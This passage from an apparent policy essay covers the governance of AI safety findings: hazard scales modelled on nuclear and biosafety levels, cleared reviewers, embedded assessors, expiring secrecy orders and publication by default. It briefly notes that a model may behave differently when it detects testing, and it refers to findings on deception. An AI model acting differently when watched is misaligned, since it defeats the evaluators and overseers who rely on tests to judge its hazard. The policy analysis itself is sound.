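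The scale would copy two existing ones. The Energy Department classes nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far an accident could do harm. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels prescribe how laboratories handle microbes. Both scales govern how people handle dangerous material, and neither makes findings secret. Scientists in high-security biological laboratories publish routinely, and Fouchier's containment measures didn't settle whether he should publish his findings. An AI scale that followed these examples would require tighter security for a dangerous system's weights but leave most papers unrestricted.

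The comparison is weaker on measurement. An operator can weigh plutonium, but a developer has to infer a model's hazard from tests, and the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The proposal would confine examiners to national security, a term that has been interpreted broadly. It also leaves open whether anyone outside the government would learn what the examiners found.

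### Reviewers who can see everything

Independent reviewers with clearances could read both the secret and public versions of a finding and judge whether the public one was honest. This is the best answer to the overlap problem, because reviewers could check the conclusions about deception even if the pages on training stayed secret. They can also publish a yes or no without revealing the evidence, much as the device at Los Alamos showed inspectors only a light.

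The value of such reviewers depends on what they are allowed to see and who chooses them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She thought that only two of the organizations could really talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. These limits did not come from secrecy law, and giving assessors security clearances would not remove them.

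Several proposals would make reviewers less dependent on a company's goodwill:

- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have the government license outside verifiers and give them access to unredacted material, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).
- Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent grave risk to the Commerce Department, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports.
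- A panel advising California's governor suggested that state officials might assign evaluators to companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes a METR employee, Rif Saurous, who told state senators that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

Assigned reviewers would have less reason to please a company, but those with security clearances would still need to please the agency that grants them. They could keep secrecy from spreading only if they could tell the public how often they thought officials had withheld too much. Osterholm could complain openly about the flu meeting because the board's recommendation and votes were public.

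### Secrets that expire

Suppose rivals have an even chance of finding a secret training method in any four-month period. The chance that it is still secret after *t* months is then 2^(−*t*/4), and a secrecy order lasting *T* months provides a share 1 − 2^(−*T*/4) of the protection that permanent secrecy could give. Six months provides about 65 per cent, a year 88 per cent and two years 98 per cent. For methods like this one, a one-year limit would give up little security and let safety researchers use the method again while it might still be useful.

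The calculation does not apply to weights, which nobody else can rediscover, or to instructions for making a pathogen, which stay dangerous for much longer. Both would need longer secrecy terms and a new review at each renewal. An expiry date also does not help other developers who need to fix a flaw this week.

Expiry dates keep research restrictions from widening only if the restrictions are harder to renew than patent secrecy orders. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that decisions to block a model be time-bound and reversible where possible. A stricter rule for research could let an agency renew a restriction once, then require approval from someone outside the agency for any further renewal.

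### Publishing safety findings by default

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that evaluation results must be publicly available. Third Way asks only that evaluations be "as transparent as practicable", which lets officials decide what is practicable. Under a firmer presumption of publication, an official who wanted to withhold a safety finding would have to identify the passage, describe the expected harm and act within a fixed time, after which the researchers could publish.

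This would reduce the incentive to overclassify. In the earlier example, the official withheld anything with more than a 1/51 chance of doing harm. If writing a justification were 7.5 times as bad for him as keeping a needless secret, his threshold would rise to 8.5/51 (about 17 per cent), which was the right level for the country. The short list of weapon-related items would have to be exempt, because it would be dangerous to discourage him from withholding something that could contribute to a catastrophe.

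If the government restricted only weights and listed items, teams working on cheaper training could publish anyway, so it would matter less whether they claimed the safety label. The presumption would mainly affect the government's own tests. It might have protected the federal testing centre's reports in 2026, when secrecy spread beyond the classified cyber tests.

A presumption that applied only to officials would still let companies keep their findings private. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would go further by requiring developers to disclose material safety and security risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a developer had to disclose every flaw it found, it might look for fewer, unless the law also required it to look.
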